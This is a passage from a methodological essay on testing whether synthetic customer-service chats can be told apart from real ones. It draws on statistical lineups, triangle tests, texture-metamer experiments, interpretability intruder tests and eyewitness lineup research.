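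*Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) describes this as a gap between the nominal and the effective number of options. The effective number is 1 divided by the probability of success when there is nothing to detect. Here it is five, although the lineup has 20 chats. Fillers that resemble one another reduce the effective number when the judge can rule them out together.

Kamitani and Shirakawa's main example comes from brain imaging, where programs try to reconstruct the picture a person was looking at. Researchers can test a reconstruction by checking whether it matches the true picture better than it matches any of 99 others. If the others show different kinds of object, a reconstruction that captures only the category, or even just the brightness, may pass. Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend choosing alternatives from the same category and measuring the guessing rate by running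 the whole test with the target absent.

For chats, the evaluator could run a blank trial by replacing the synthetic chat with a real router chat. If judges pick this stand-in 20% of the time, the guessing rate is 20%, not 5%. Police face the same problem when the fillers in a lineup don't fit the witness's description.

### How often a lineup finds a real difference

The power of a lineup test is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when the hidden item is different. Suppose 20 observers each see their own lineup of 20 items. At least four must pick correctly for a p-value below 0.05, since three correct picks give 0.075. If the difference is subtle and each observer has a 15% chance of finding the item, three times the guessing rate, the experiment will detect the difference only 35% of the time. If each observer has a 30% chance, the power is 89%.

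Majumder and colleagues ran ten online experiments with 2,321 participants to examine what else affects success. People's skill varied substantially, but the difficulty of the lineup mattered most. In a lineup of average difficulty, a graduate degree added about four percentage points to the success rate. Practice made people faster but not noticeably more accurate, and the position of the real plot in the grid had no effect.

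The same three researchers had compared lineups with conventional tests a year earlier, in *Validation of Visual Statistical Inference, Applied to Linear Models*. The lineups had similar power to a t-test under simple conditions, and did much better when contaminated data violated the t-test's assumptions. *Variations of Q-Q Plots* (2015) also found lineups more powerful than traditional tests of whether data are normally distributed.

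A larger comparison had the opposite result. In *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests*, Li, Cook and colleagues (2024) studied residuals, the differences between the data and a regression model's predictions. If the model is right, a plot of the residuals should be a shapeless band. The researchers simulated data with one of two defects, either a curve the model missed or a spread that changed from one side of the plot to the other. They collected 7,974 judgments from 443 people on 1,152 lineups of 20 plots. Observers could pick several plots or none. The researchers also used lineups with no defective plot to measure how picks cluster by chance.

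For their main results, they compared the observers with a conventional test designed for each defect:

| Defect in the hidden plot | Conventional test detected it | Lineup detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed curve | 69% | 32% |
| Changing spread | 76% | 56% |

The lineups detected only one defect that the conventional test missed. Li and colleagues conclude that the conventional tests are too sensitive, because they flag defects too small to matter. They judge from sample plots that a missed curve becomes a problem at an effect size of about 3 to 3.5 on a logarithmic scale. The lineups began to reject at about 3.25, and the conventional test at about 2.

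This argument is reasonable for an analyst deciding whether a model is good enough, although it partly judges the eye by the eye's own standard. It is much less reassuring for an evaluator trying to show that two things are the same. Every hidden plot in the table had a real defect, and observers failed to establish it in 68% of the lineups with a missed curve.

### How many failures are enough?

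Suppose judges read 20 lineups of five chats and find the synthetic one four times, which matches the 20% expected from guessing. The 95% confidence interval for their true success rate runs from 6% to 44%, so they may be more than twice as good as guessing. With 20 correct answers in 100 lineups, the interval still runs from 13% to 29%.

To show that the chats are nearly indistinguishable, the evaluator has to reverse the burden of proof. They first choose an equivalence margin, the smallest difference that would matter, and then try to reject the hypothesis that the true difference is at least that large. If a success rate of 25% would matter, the observed rate over n lineups must fall below

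0.25 − 1.645 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / n)

With 203 lineups this threshold is 20%, so judges who are purely guessing would still fail to demonstrate equivalence about half the time. To give them an 80% chance of doing so, the evaluator needs

n = [1.645 × √(0.25 × 0.75) + 0.842 × √(0.2 × 0.8)]² / 0.05² ≈ 440

Ruling out a detection rate of 25% takes about 440 lineups for an 80% chance of success and about 600 for a 90% chance. Lowering that limit to 22.5% raises the requirement for an 80% chance to almost 1,700. Judges might also find the fakes less often than they would by guessing, if the fakes are hyperrealistic. Ruling out 15% as well as 25% takes about 550 lineups for an 80% chance.

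The margin depends on what the evaluator wants the chats for, so statistics can't determine it. A success rate of 25% in lineups of five corresponds to a d′ of about 0.2, close to that of the *OSynth* raters. Ruling out the same sensitivity with pairs would take just under 500 of them, so the judges would read fewer than 1,000 chats instead of the 2,200 needed with lineups of five.

An average near the guessing rate doesn't show that nobody can find the fakes. Suppose 55 judges read eight lineups each. If one judge is always right and the others guess, the average should be about 21.5%, which just passes the test. But a guesser would get all eight right only once in about 390,000 attempts, so the evaluator should look at each judge's results too.

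The result also depends on the fillers. Mason, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Colour Blinded by the Noise*, point out that random noise can produce a visible pattern, so a plot that nobody picks may still contain a pattern. Similarly, a synthetic customer who suddenly changes the subject may go unnoticed among real customers who do the same. The synthetic chat is then realistic, but it may still read badly.

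### Convincing chats and a convincing collection

A statistician's plot usually shows a whole data set, while a chat is only one example of a generator's output. Suppose half of a company's real chats are about routers and half are about bills, and a generator writes flawless chats about routers but none about bills. Judges who don't know this will do no better than guessing in any lineup, even though the generated collection as a whole is badly wrong.

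The evaluator could hide a bundle of ten synthetic chats among bundles of ten real ones. Only about one real bundle in a thousand would contain no chats about bills, so a synthetic bundle without any would be easier to notice. Bundling might work for faces, which a judge can take in at a glance, but with chats the judge would have to read 50 of them to compare five bundles.

Programs don't have this problem, and they can compare an item with far more alternatives than a person could. *Automated Assessment of Residual Plots with Computer Vision Models* (2024) describes a program that estimates how far a plot departs from a good one and compares the result with those for simulated plots. With 19 simulated plots, the lowest possible p-value is 0.05, the same as for a single human observer. With 999, it is 0.001.

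Researchers test a whole collection with a classifier two-sample test. They mix equal numbers of real and synthetic items, train a classifier on part of the mixture, and measure its accuracy on the rest. If the two kinds of item come from the same distribution, the expected accuracy is 50%, and the p-value comes from the same formula as for a lineup with m = 2. Veyret and colleagues, who ran such a test, credit the method to a 2017 paper by Lopez-Paz and Oquab.

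With the generator that never mentions bills, the classifier can learn to label every chat about a bill real and every router chat synthetic. It will label all the synthetic chats and half the real ones correctly, an accuracy of 75%. In a lineup of five, a human judge who had learned the same rule would find the fake 39% of the time instead of 20%. The classifier has an advantage here because it has been trained on enough of the generator's output to detect what is missing.

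This could help explain why Veyret and colleagues' classifier easily recognised synthetic chats that their volunteers found almost as realistic as real ones. The researchers suggest that synthetic chats may each seem plausible without being representative as a group. But missing variety probably isn't the whole explanation. If the chats were individually perfect, they would have to cover less than 5% of the range of real chats to produce the classifier's score of 97.7%. A rough measure of variety, the share of phrases that aren't repeats, was 0.65 for the simulator and 0.67 for real chats. It seems more likely that most of the synthetic chats contain traces that the volunteers missed or didn't consider important.

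Those traces go beyond style. Veyret and colleagues had a language model translate all the chats into polite English, then trained a simpler classifier that counts words and short phrases. It was still right 96.1% of the time. But the researchers question whether their classifiers rely on features irrelevant to realism, and accuracy alone doesn't show whether they do.

Their results also depended heavily on what counted as an item. For one small simulator model, Gemma, the main classifier's accuracy was 63.6% on single customer messages it wrote in reply to real conversations, but 98.6% on whole chats. A whole chat gives the classifier more text to examine, and the model's mistakes can build up because it also writes the agent's side.

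A classifier score close to 50% doesn't prove that the collections are the same either. On Gemma's single messages, the main classifier scored 63.6%, while the word-counting classifier scored 60.6%, and only 58% after translation. An evaluator who had used only the weakest of these tests would have thought the messages more realistic, and a stronger classifier than any of these might score higher still.

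## Does it matter whether the judge is told what to look for?

In the statistical lineups, observers picked the plot that seemed most different, without being told what a real plot should look like. Similarly, judges in an oddity test on chats answer "Which of these is different?" instead of "Which of these is synthetic?" With three chats, a judge who guesses will be right one time in three on either question, but a judge who can partly tell the chats apart will score much lower on the vaguer one, even if the chats and the judge's ability to tell them apart are the same.

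### Picking the extreme item or the leftover one

Sensory scientists, who study taste and smell, have worked out why. Their usual oddity test, the triangle test, has three items, two of them from the same batch. Frijters (1980), in *Three-stimulus procedures in olfactory psychophysics*, describes the rule a judge follows in each task. If the question names a quality, such as "Which smells strongest?", the judge picks the item with the most extreme impression. If it is only "Which is the odd one?", the judge finds the two items that seem most alike and picks the one left over. Christensen, in *Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR*, calls picking the extreme item "skimming" and picking the leftover one "comparison of distances". The natural extension of the second rule to more than three items is to pick the one farthest from the rest.

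Suppose a judge scores three chats on how fake they seem, giving the two real ones 0.2 and 1.4 and the synthetic one 2.0. If the judge is asked for the synthetic chat, it picks the one with the highest score and is right. But if it is asked which chat differs from the other two, it picks the real chat at 0.2, because 1.4 and 2.0 are closest together.

The share of correct answers to "Which is synthetic?" comes from the lineup formula given earlier. For the triangle test, Christensen gives

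share correct = 2 ∫ [Φ(−z√3 + d′√(2/3)) + Φ(−z√3 − d′√(2/3))] φ(z) dz, for z from 0 upwards

Here z stands for the gap between the two real chats. The synthetic chat has to lie farther from both of them than they lie from each other. The part of the formula with +d′ covers cases where it seems more fake than both, and the part with −d′ covers cases where it seems more real than both. With three items, the two questions give these scores:

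| d′ | "Which is synthetic?" | "Which is different?" |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 21% | 36% |
| 0 (guessing) | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 36% |
| 1 | 63% | 42% |
| 2 | 87% | 60% |
| 3 | 97% | 78% |

At a d′ of 1, an evaluator who wants an 80% chance of showing that judges beat guessing needs about 16 lineups of three or about 200 triangle tests. The gap is far wider for subtle fakes because, as Christensen notes, the triangle curve is flat near a d′ of zero. For the simulated meetings in *OSynth*, where d′ was about 0.22, the evaluator would need roughly 350 lineups of three or more than 60,000 triangle tests.

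The triangle test also hides the direction of the difference. Changing the sign of d′ leaves the formula unchanged, so judges pick out hyperrealistic fakes 36% of the time, the same rate as for slightly unconvincing ones. In a lineup, they would pick out the hyperrealistic fakes 21% of the time, which is below chance, so the evaluator would at least know that something was unusual.

Part of the loss comes from not knowing what is normal. A support manager who has read thousands of chats might know exactly what an average real one is like, and could pick whichever chat is farthest from that. At a d′ of 1, the manager would be right 49% of the time, compared with 42% for a judge who has seen only the three chats. Knowing which way fakes differ from real chats would raise the score to 63%.

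### The paradox of discriminatory non-discriminators

People who pick the wrong sample in a triangle test often pick the right one when asked which of the same three is strongest. Sensory scientists called this the paradox of discriminatory non-discriminators, because the same people seem both unable and able to tell the samples apart. Frijters's *Obituary* (2022) in *Chemical Senses* describes how he resolved it. Both tasks have a guessing rate of one in three, but they require different judgments, and people asked for the strongest sample already know in which direction the target differs.

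The model reproduces the paradox without changing the judge. At a d′ of 1, the judge gets 58% of triangle tests wrong. In about 46% of those failures, the target gave the strongest impression of the three items, so the judge would have found it if asked to pick the strongest.

Frijters tested the explanation on 18 employees of a poultry research institute. They smelled paper strips dipped in linalyl acetate, a scented chemical, at one of seven strengths. Each trial had three strips, normally two of one strength and one of another, and on separate occasions he asked for the odd, the strongest or the weakest strip. When one of the two strengths was the highest of the seven, people picked the right strip 57% of the time if asked for the odd one, 78% if asked for the strongest and 72% if asked for the weakest. Converted to d′, these scores are about 1.8, 1.6 and 1.3. These values are noisy because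 each percentage comes from 54 or 108 answers. Across all the strengths, d′ rose with concentration at a similar rate for all three questions, and the differences were not statistically significant.

He also included blank trials with three identical strips, and the answers depended on position. People asked for the strongest strip chose the first one 43% of the time, and people asked for the weakest chose the last one 44% of the time. When asked for the odd strip, people chose the middle one only 24% of the time. Frijters attributes all three patterns to the nose adapting, so that each strip smells a little weaker than the one before. The middle strip then tends to fall between the other two in strength and rarely seems odd. A judge who grows more suspicious while reading chats could show the same pattern, choosing the last chat as synthetic and seldom choosing the middle one as different.

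The sensory results only partly apply to synthetic text, because everybody knows what a stronger smell is, but a judge may not know what makes a chat synthetic. If the generator writes clean prose, a judge who expects fakes to have clumsy grammar will pick the worst-written real chat and could score below chance.

Experimenters can train judges to recognize which item is real. *How Sensitive Is the Human Visual System to the Local Statistics* describes a test in which people chose which of two textures consisted of samples from natural images. They had 20 practice trials for each model that produced the imitations, and a tone after every answer indicated whether they were right. After a mistake, they saw the pair again with the correct texture framed. Untrained judges of chats who are given only the word "synthetic" may score no better than the results in the right-hand column of the table.

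### Synthetic images among originals

Vision researchers use oddity tests when they can't say in advance what a flaw will look like. They choose a set of measurements the eye might rely on, generate a new image that matches a photograph on all of them, and ask people to find it among originals. If people can't, the measurements may be all the eye uses under those conditions.

In *Using Computational Models to Study Texture Representations in the Human Visual System*, Balas (2005) tested a generator that starts from random noise and adjusts it to match four sets of statistics from a photographed texture. Sixteen people took part, eight in each of two experiments. They saw three patches at once for a quarter of a second, each 3.5 degrees from where they were looking, and picked the odd one. All three patches were different pieces of texture, so nobody could find the odd one by matching details.

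In one experiment, Balas left out one set of statistics at a time. Without the set that describes overall brightness and contrast, people found the odd patch nearly every time. Leaving out the correlations between the strengths of edges made the fakes significantly easier to find in textures made of irregular, separate elements, but not in repeating patterns. The other experiment started with brightness and contrast alone, which were nowhere near enough to hide the fakes, and added the other sets one at a time. For irregular textures, adding the edge correlations made the fakes about as hard to find as those that matched all the statistics.

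Each omission produced a different flaw, so a question about any particular flaw would have suited only some of these fakes, while the oddity question worked for all of them. Even with all four sets in place, almost everyone scored above 33%, so the full generator's textures weren't perfect either.

Wallis, Funke and colleagues (2017), in *A parametric texture model based on deep convolutional features*, compared this generator with a newer one based on a neural network trained to recognise objects. Observers again saw three patches, either in a brief glimpse away from the centre of gaze or with time to look directly at each one. The researchers counted how many of 12 textures each generator could imitate without observers telling the difference:

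| Viewing | Older generator | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Brief glimpse | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Free inspection | 4 of 12 | 9 of 12 |

The older generator did slightly better in a glimpse and much worse under inspection, so which generator looked better depended on the viewing conditions. In a related conference abstract, Funke, Wallis and colleagues (2017) report that two of the three textures the neural network failed on were strongly repetitive. A further adjustment, which matched the amount of coarse and fine detail in the image, greatly improved both repetitive textures.

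In a triangle test, people's failure to tell the difference is weak evidence that two things look the same. Someone with a d′ of 0.5 scores only 36% on average, and an experiment needs well over 2,000 trials to distinguish that reliably from the 33% expected by chance. Some of the textures that passed might have failed if the researchers had asked which patch was artificial and trained people to answer.

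Still, Wallis, Bethge and Wichmann (2016), in *Testing models of peripheral encoding using metamerism in an oddity paradigm*, chose a three-item oddity test because they wanted high sensitivity to departures from natural images. A later experiment shows how the test can be sensitive despite the theory. In *Image content is more important than Bouma's Law for scene metamers* (2019), Wallis, Funke and colleagues showed three images in succession, two of them copies of the same original, so any variation between those two came from the observer's own eyes and memory.

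Eight people took part, including two of the researchers. Each image appeared for a fifth of a second, with a one-second gap before the next. An eye tracker ended the trial if the participant looked more than 1.5 degrees from the centre. The odd image could be the original or the synthetic one, so always choosing the more artificial-looking image would not have reliably identified it.

The generator averaged texture statistics over regions that grew larger towards the edge of the picture. Every observer in the new experiment scored well above chance when each region was about half as wide as its distance from the centre of gaze, although earlier work by Freeman and Simoncelli had suggested that people couldn't notice the averaging at that size. For scenes with objects and sharp edges, people could still find the odd image when the regions were only a quarter as wide as that distance. Grass,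 gravel and similar textures were easier to imitate.

The software also left a faint wedge-shaped flaw in its images, which observers could have learned to spot. When the researchers covered that part of every image and repeated the hardest conditions, people still did better than chance on the scenes. An evaluator of chats needs the same kind of check, because a judge could pick the synthetic chat by noticing a stray formatting mark rather than an unnatural customer.

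Exact copies wouldn't work for chats, because a reader who saw the same chat twice would pick the one that wasn't repeated without considering how real it seemed.

### What the fake should be compared with

Freeman and Simoncelli got a more favourable result partly because their observers compared synthetic images only with one another. Wallis and colleagues point out that this can make a poor generator look perfect. For example, two patches of random noise with the same brightness and contrast as a photograph are easy to tell from the photograph but hard to tell from each other.

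They included such comparisons in their own experiment. Even with the largest averaging regions, which distorted the pictures badly, people found the odd image only 58% of the time when all three were synthetic. The researchers wondered whether the oddity test was too hard, so they repeated the experiment with a task in which people saw two images and said which one matched a third. People again did poorly with synthetic images.

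Broderick, Rufo and colleagues (2023), in *Foveated metamers of the early visual system*, also found that people could tell a synthetic image from a natural one in cases where they couldn't tell two synthetic images apart. They used two simpler generators and much larger pictures. They suggest that because people can't tell one sample of noise from another, synthetic images generated from noise also look somewhat alike. When the researchers started from photographs instead, pairs of synthetic images became easier to tell apart, but the synthetic images were no easier to tell from the originals.

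The evaluator therefore has to use real chats as fillers. If judges can't distinguish last year's generated chats from this year's, both sets may be excellent, or both may share a flaw, such as customers who apologise in every message. Only a comparison with real chats can show which is true.

This question also complicates the reversed lineup, in which the real item stands among fakes. *Contrast negation and texture synthesis differentially disrupt natural texture appearance* (2012) compares the two arrangements. Thirteen people looked at four patches for as long as they liked and picked the odd one, which was synthetic in half the trials and real in the rest. With photographs of fruit and vegetables, a real patch among synthetic ones was easier to find than a synthetic patch among real ones, but the opposite was true with abstract paintings.

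The study had predicted an advantage for real patches because synthesis may remove differences between patches, and an odd item stands out more among uniform fillers. The results for fruit and vegetables fit this prediction, but those for paintings did not. The interaction was modest (p = 0.033), so it can't be used to predict which arrangement will be easier for a new kind of material.

### Intruder tests

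In machine learning, Chang and colleagues (2009) used a similar task to test whether topic models, which sort the words in a large collection of texts into themes, produce themes that make sense to people. They added a word from elsewhere to the words of a theme and asked people to find the intruder. "Invoice" is easy to spot among "router", "modem", "cable" and "signal", but people could only guess if the theme were "router", "Tuesday", "blue" and "however".

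Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, apply the idea to the internal activity of language models. A tool called a sparse autoencoder breaks this activity into thousands of features, each of which responds to certain passages of text. To test whether a feature has a recognisable meaning, they gave a judge four short passages that activate it and one that doesn't, and asked which was the intruder, a task where random guessing is right 20% of the time.

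The two researchers did the human judging themselves and were right 65% of the time on average across 56 features. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores put the features in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.85, but were generally lower.

The intruder in this test is ordinary text that nobody has tried to make blend in. A high score means that a judge can recognise something the other four passages have in common, which counts in the feature's favour. A realism test uses nearly the same task, but there a high score means the intruder is easy to tell from the real items. The score always depends on both the group and the intruder, so the researcher has to hold one constant to learn about the other. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same five-item format for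 features of a model that predicts protein shapes, and it counts a feature as interpretable if the judge finds the intruder at least half the time. That rate doesn't measure how natural the intruding stretch of protein looks.

Another experiment by Paulo and Belrose shows how strongly the group can affect the result. All five passages activated the same feature, but the intruder did so more weakly or more strongly than the rest. Llama 3.1 70B found a weak example hidden among the strongest ones 51% of the time, but it found a strong example hidden among weak ones only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Passages that barely activate a feature probably have little in common, so one of them often looks more out of place than the strong example does.

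Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic (2026), in *Mine, Sample, Render*, use this effect to measure variety. They had GPT-5.5 design ten web pages from a plain prompt and another ten from the same prompt with a list of design features sampled from a large collection of pages. A model that can read images looked at screenshots of all 20 and chose the page most unlike the others. The researchers removed that page, shuffled the rest and repeated this until ten were left. Depending on the collection, 95% to 98% of the removed pages came from the set with sampled features. With Kimi K2.6 as the designer, the share was 76% to 81%.

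The result shows that pages from the plain prompt resembled one another and the others didn't. It can't show that either set was realistic, because all 20 pages were synthetic. Early removal also doesn't mean that an item is bad. Triaridis and colleagues ran the same contest with folding chairs that GPT-6 Astra designed in 3D, and had an agent rate the chairs' quality out of 100. Chairs with sampled features were removed earliest on average and scored 83.6. Chairs from a run in which GPT-6 Astra had to make each design different from the last were removed next and scored 70.8. Chairs it designed independently stayed in longest and scored 82.4.

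If a pool contains ten bland synthetic chats and ten varied real ones, a judge who follows this procedure may well remove the real chats first.

### When a real chat is the odd one out

Genuine outliers can greatly distort an oddity test. In an extreme case, a generator always produces the perfectly average chat, while real chats vary widely. In a triangle test, the synthetic chat is then the odd one out only if both real chats differ from it in the same direction and neither is more than twice as far away as the other. That happens about 20% of the time, well below the 33% expected from guessing. The low score would make the generator seem very realistic, even though writing the same average chat every time is a poor imitation of real customers.

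Naming the attribute reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If the judge asks how fake each chat seems, and real chats vary widely on that scale, the average chat will rank as the most fake 25% of the time. But a real chat can then draw the choice away from the synthetic one only by seeming fake. In an oddity test, it can also do so by seeming unusually human, or by being the only chat that is long, angry or about a bill. Chats differ in so many ways that this is probably a larger disadvantage than the one in the table, which assumes that items differ on a single dimension.

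The argument for the oddity question is that the judge doesn't need a theory of what synthetic text looks like. New generators make different mistakes from old ones, so a judge who has learned to look for last year's stock phrases may overlook a synthetic customer who never interrupts or never forgets an account number. A judge asked only which chat is different can pick that one without being able to explain why.

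The advantage disappears if the odd chat is always the synthetic one and judges learn after each trial whether they were right. They soon discover what the fakes have in common and start picking the chat that shows it most strongly, and the evaluator can no longer tell which formula applies. Frijters recommends either mixing the triplets, so that the odd item is sometimes the stronger and sometimes the weaker one, or openly asking judges to pick the strongest item. With chats, mixing would mean using one real chat and two synthetic ones in half the trials. He also suggests replacing "Which is the odd one?" with "Which two are most similar?", because people often find that all three samples differ.

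To measure how detectable a generator's chats are, it is better to ask judges "Which is synthetic?", preferably after some practice with feedback. Asking which chat is the odd one out is more useful earlier, when nobody yet knows what to train judges to notice. An evaluator could match the real chats to the synthetic one for topic and length, run a few dozen odd-one-out trials and ask judges for their reasons. If judges keep mentioning that one customer was angrier than the others, the real chats need closer matching. If they keep mentioning that a customer answered every question in order, the evaluator can add that to the training.

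## What have police lineups shown about one suspect among fillers?

A witness at a police lineup is looking for one person, much as a judge asked "Which of these is synthetic?" is looking for one kind of chat, but the person may not be there. Psychologists have argued for more than 30 years about how best to run lineups. Much of the dispute is over whether fillers help witnesses tell guilty suspects from innocent ones, or only make some mistakes harmless because the witness picks a filler instead of an innocent suspect.

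### Why a witness may answer "none"

In a showup, the police show the witness only the suspect and ask whether this is the culprit. In a lineup, they put the suspect among fillers, similar-looking people they know are innocent. American police most often use five fillers and British police eight (Menne, Winter and colleagues, 2023, *The effects of lineup size on the processes underlying eyewitness decisions*).

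The police may have the wrong suspect. Wixted and Mickes (2025), in *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, estimate that 65% of the suspects in a set of real lineups in Houston were innocent. If witnesses had to choose somebody, they would pick an innocent person whenever the culprit was missing. Witnesses can therefore answer "none of these", and police are advised to tell them beforehand that the culprit may or may not be present.

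In experiments, participants watch a staged crime, so the researchers know who is guilty. Some participants then see a culprit-present lineup, while others see a culprit-absent lineup, in which an innocent suspect replaces the culprit and the right answer is "none", as in a blank trial. The table gives results from an earlier experiment that *The impact of fillers on lineup performance* (Wetmore, McAdoo and colleagues, 2017) re-analysed.

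| Witness's answer | Showup, guilty suspect | Showup, innocent suspect | Lineup, guilty suspect | Lineup, innocent suspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The suspect | 59% | 41% | 73% | 20% |
| A filler | – | – | 9% | 42% |
| Nobody | 41% | 59% | 18% | 38% |

Witnesses identified more of the guilty suspects and fewer of the innocent ones from a lineup than when they saw the suspect alone. When the culprit was absent, 62% of witnesses wrongly picked somebody from the lineup, compared with 41% who wrongly picked the lone suspect. But two-thirds of the mistaken lineup picks were fillers, whom the police would never have charged.

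### Reading an ROC curve

Lineup procedures are often hard to compare because one that makes witnesses more cautious reduces both correct and false identifications. Researchers separate caution from accuracy with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. They ask witnesses how confident they are, count only the most confident identifications, and then add the less confident ones step by step.

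Wixted and Mickes analysed a laboratory experiment by Ayala and colleagues in which 2,773 people saw lineups of six faces, with all six shown at once. The experiment designated no innocent suspect, so Wixted and Mickes counted a sixth of the choices from culprit-absent lineups as false identifications of a suspect.

| Identifications counted | Guilty suspects identified | Innocent suspects identified |
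|---|---|---|
| High confidence only | 30% | 0.7% |
| High and medium | 46% | 2.1% |
| All | 64% | 6.8% |

Each row is a point on the curve, with false identifications on the horizontal axis and correct ones on the vertical. Witnesses who are more cautious but remember equally well should fall lower on the same curve. A better procedure should give a higher curve, with more correct identifications for the same number of false ones. Researchers usually compare the area under part of each curve.

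The curves can mislead when the procedures have different structures. In a fair lineup of six, even witnesses who always choose somebody will pick an innocent suspect only one time in six, so the curve stops at 17%, while a showup's curve continues to 100%. Kaesler, Dunn and colleagues (2020), in *Do sequential lineups impair underlying discriminability?*, calculated curves for lineups of one to six people, using simulated witnesses with equally good memories (a d′ of 1). The curves still differed in shape as well as endpoint. A higher curve can therefore be a reason for police to use a procedure, but it doesn't show that the procedure helps witnesses recognise a face.

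### Two explanations of the lineup's advantage

Gary Wells and colleagues attribute the advantage to filler siphoning, in which fillers draw choices away from the suspect. When the culprit is absent, nobody in a fair lineup matches the witness's memory especially well, so mistaken choices spread over all six people. A guilty suspect loses fewer choices to the fillers because he usually matches the memory better than they do. *Fair Lineups Improve Outside Observers' Discriminability, Not Eyewitnesses' Discriminability*, which defends this account, compares lineups with good fillers to lineups with poor ones. It argues that good fillers help people who know which members are fillers. A detective can dismiss the choice of a filler as a mistake, even if the witness is no better at recognising the culprit.

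John Wixted and Laura Mickes proposed a different explanation in 2014, called diagnostic feature detection. Suppose a witness remembers a thin young man with a moustache and wide-set eyes. In a showup, a suspect with a moustache may seem to fit. In a lineup where all six men have moustaches, the witness can see that the moustache doesn't help pick out the culprit and pay attention to the eyes instead. If this explanation is right, fillers improve the witness's own ability to tell guilty suspects from innocent ones, so d′ should be higher in lineups than in showups.

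Which explanation is right matters for evaluating synthetic chats. If comparison helps, real chats placed beside a synthetic one could show the judge that spelling mistakes and abrupt endings are ordinary. If the effect is due only to siphoning, the real chats just draw some of the judge's accusations away from the fake.

Siphoning would not necessarily raise the ROC curve. Colloff and Wixted (2019), in *Why are lineups better than showups?*, note that greater caution also reduces false identifications proportionally more than correct ones, but only moves the result along the same curve. They say nobody has specified why siphoning should raise the curve instead.

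Wetmore and colleagues looked for such an effect with WITNESS, a computer simulation of eyewitness decisions. It represents each face as 100 random numbers. In most of their runs, the simulated witness's memory kept about 30% of the culprit's numbers and replaced the rest with noise. The witness scores each face by how well it matches that memory, and picks the best match if its score exceeds a threshold. In this model, fillers can siphon choices from the suspect, but the witness can't use them to learn which features to ignore.

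In fair lineups whose members all closely resembled the culprit, siphoning gave lineups a small advantage over showups. With weaker resemblance the advantage disappeared, and increasing lineup size from three people to six or twelve added nothing. The researchers then fitted the model to the experiment in the first table. It reproduced the lineup results closely but predicted that only 11% of showup witnesses would accuse the innocent suspect, when 41% did.

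The simulation fit the data well once the researchers let some witnesses be more cautious than others. This variation left lineups almost unchanged and made showups worse, whereas supporters of siphoning had predicted that it would make lineups better. Wetmore and colleagues treat this as a new explanation, in which fillers reduce the effect of differences in caution. Described informally, this is close to siphoning, because a witness who would accuse anyone can only accuse the suspect in a showup but can harmlessly pick one of five fillers in a lineup.

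### Fillers that nobody can choose

Colloff and Wixted tested the two accounts on people, using a procedure they call the simultaneous showup. Participants look at the suspect and five similar faces for ten seconds. A red border then appears around the suspect, and participants are told that the other five men are not suspects and are there only to help. They then say whether the man in the border committed the crime. Participants can't choose a filler, so the fillers can't draw mistaken choices away from the suspect, but participants can still compare the faces.

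In the first experiment, 1,041 students watched two 30-second films, one of a mugging and one of a graffiti attack. After each film they worked on puzzles for four minutes and then saw either an ordinary showup or a simultaneous one. Over both films together, the extra faces made no difference. For each film separately, d′ was as follows:

| Film | Suspect alone | Suspect with five other faces |
|---|---|---|
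| Graffiti | 1.12 | 1.48 |
| Mugging | 0.59 | 0.25 |

The improvement for the graffiti film was barely significant (p = 0.045) and the decline for the mugging film was not significant, as measured by the partial area under the ROC curve. Colloff and Wixted attributed the mugging result to an innocent suspect who looked too much like the mugger. In a separate study with the same six faces, 45% of the people who chose somebody chose the innocent suspect, compared with about 17% expected in a fair lineup.

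The researchers proposed that explanation after seeing the results, so they replaced this man and one of the fillers and repeated the experiment with 1,003 new students. A third experiment added ordinary lineups. Across the three experiments, which included more than 3,600 people, they report that the surrounding faces made participants better at distinguishing guilty suspects from innocent ones, as diagnostic feature detection predicts.

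The red border may not fully prevent siphoning. A participant who thinks another man looks more like the culprit can't pick him, but may answer "no" for that reason. Schuetter (2022), in *Diagnostic Featural Detection or Filler Siphoning*, repeated the procedure and asked participants how the other photographs had influenced them, to check whether siphoning was still happening covertly. *Thinking outside the red box* (2024) also questions whether the simultaneous showup can separate the two accounts. The experiments are good evidence that nearby faces can help even when participants can't pick them, but weaker evidence about how they help.

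The procedure would suit synthetic chats. An evaluator could mark one chat, show it to a judge beside five others labelled as real, and ask whether the marked one is synthetic. If half the marked chats were real, the judge could compare each one with real chats but couldn't assume that a fake was present.

### How a witness might choose from six faces

Any d′ calculated from lineup answers depends on an assumption about how witnesses decide. In the independent-observations model, the witness finds the most familiar face and chooses it if its familiarity exceeds a threshold c. With N people in the lineup, the chance of identifying the culprit is

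share correct = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx, for x from c upwards

This is the lineup formula given earlier, except that impressions below c now lead to the answer "none".

In the integration model, the witness adds up the familiarity of all the faces to decide whether the culprit is present, then picks the most familiar face. In the ensemble model, the witness compares the most familiar face with the lineup's average. Suppose one face has a familiarity of 1.9 and the other five have 1.5. Under the independent-observations model, a witness with a threshold of 1.2 chooses the first face. An ensemble witness may well choose nobody, because that face is only about 0.3 above the average. If the most familiar face instead has 0.9 and the rest have −0.3, the ensemble witness may choose it because it is 1.0 above the average, while the independent-observations witness chooses nobody because it is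 below the threshold.

Subtracting the average removes whatever all six faces have in common, so the ensemble model puts diagnostic feature detection into mathematical form. It predicts that witnesses will do better when the familiarity of the faces rises and falls together. Existing data don't clearly favour the model. Kaesler and colleagues fitted all three models to data from the simultaneous lineups in a new experiment. The ensemble model fitted best, but the other two also fitted acceptably.

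Meyer, Colloff and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling witnesses to actively explore faces and reinstate study-test pose*, looked for this correlation between faces and never found it reliably different from zero. They let some participants rotate the lineup faces on screen. For culprits first seen in profile, d′ was 1.04 with rotatable faces and 0.60 with ordinary photographs. They attribute the improvement to witnesses seeing more of the features that differ between people, rather than to a stronger correlation that would help cancel the features the faces share.

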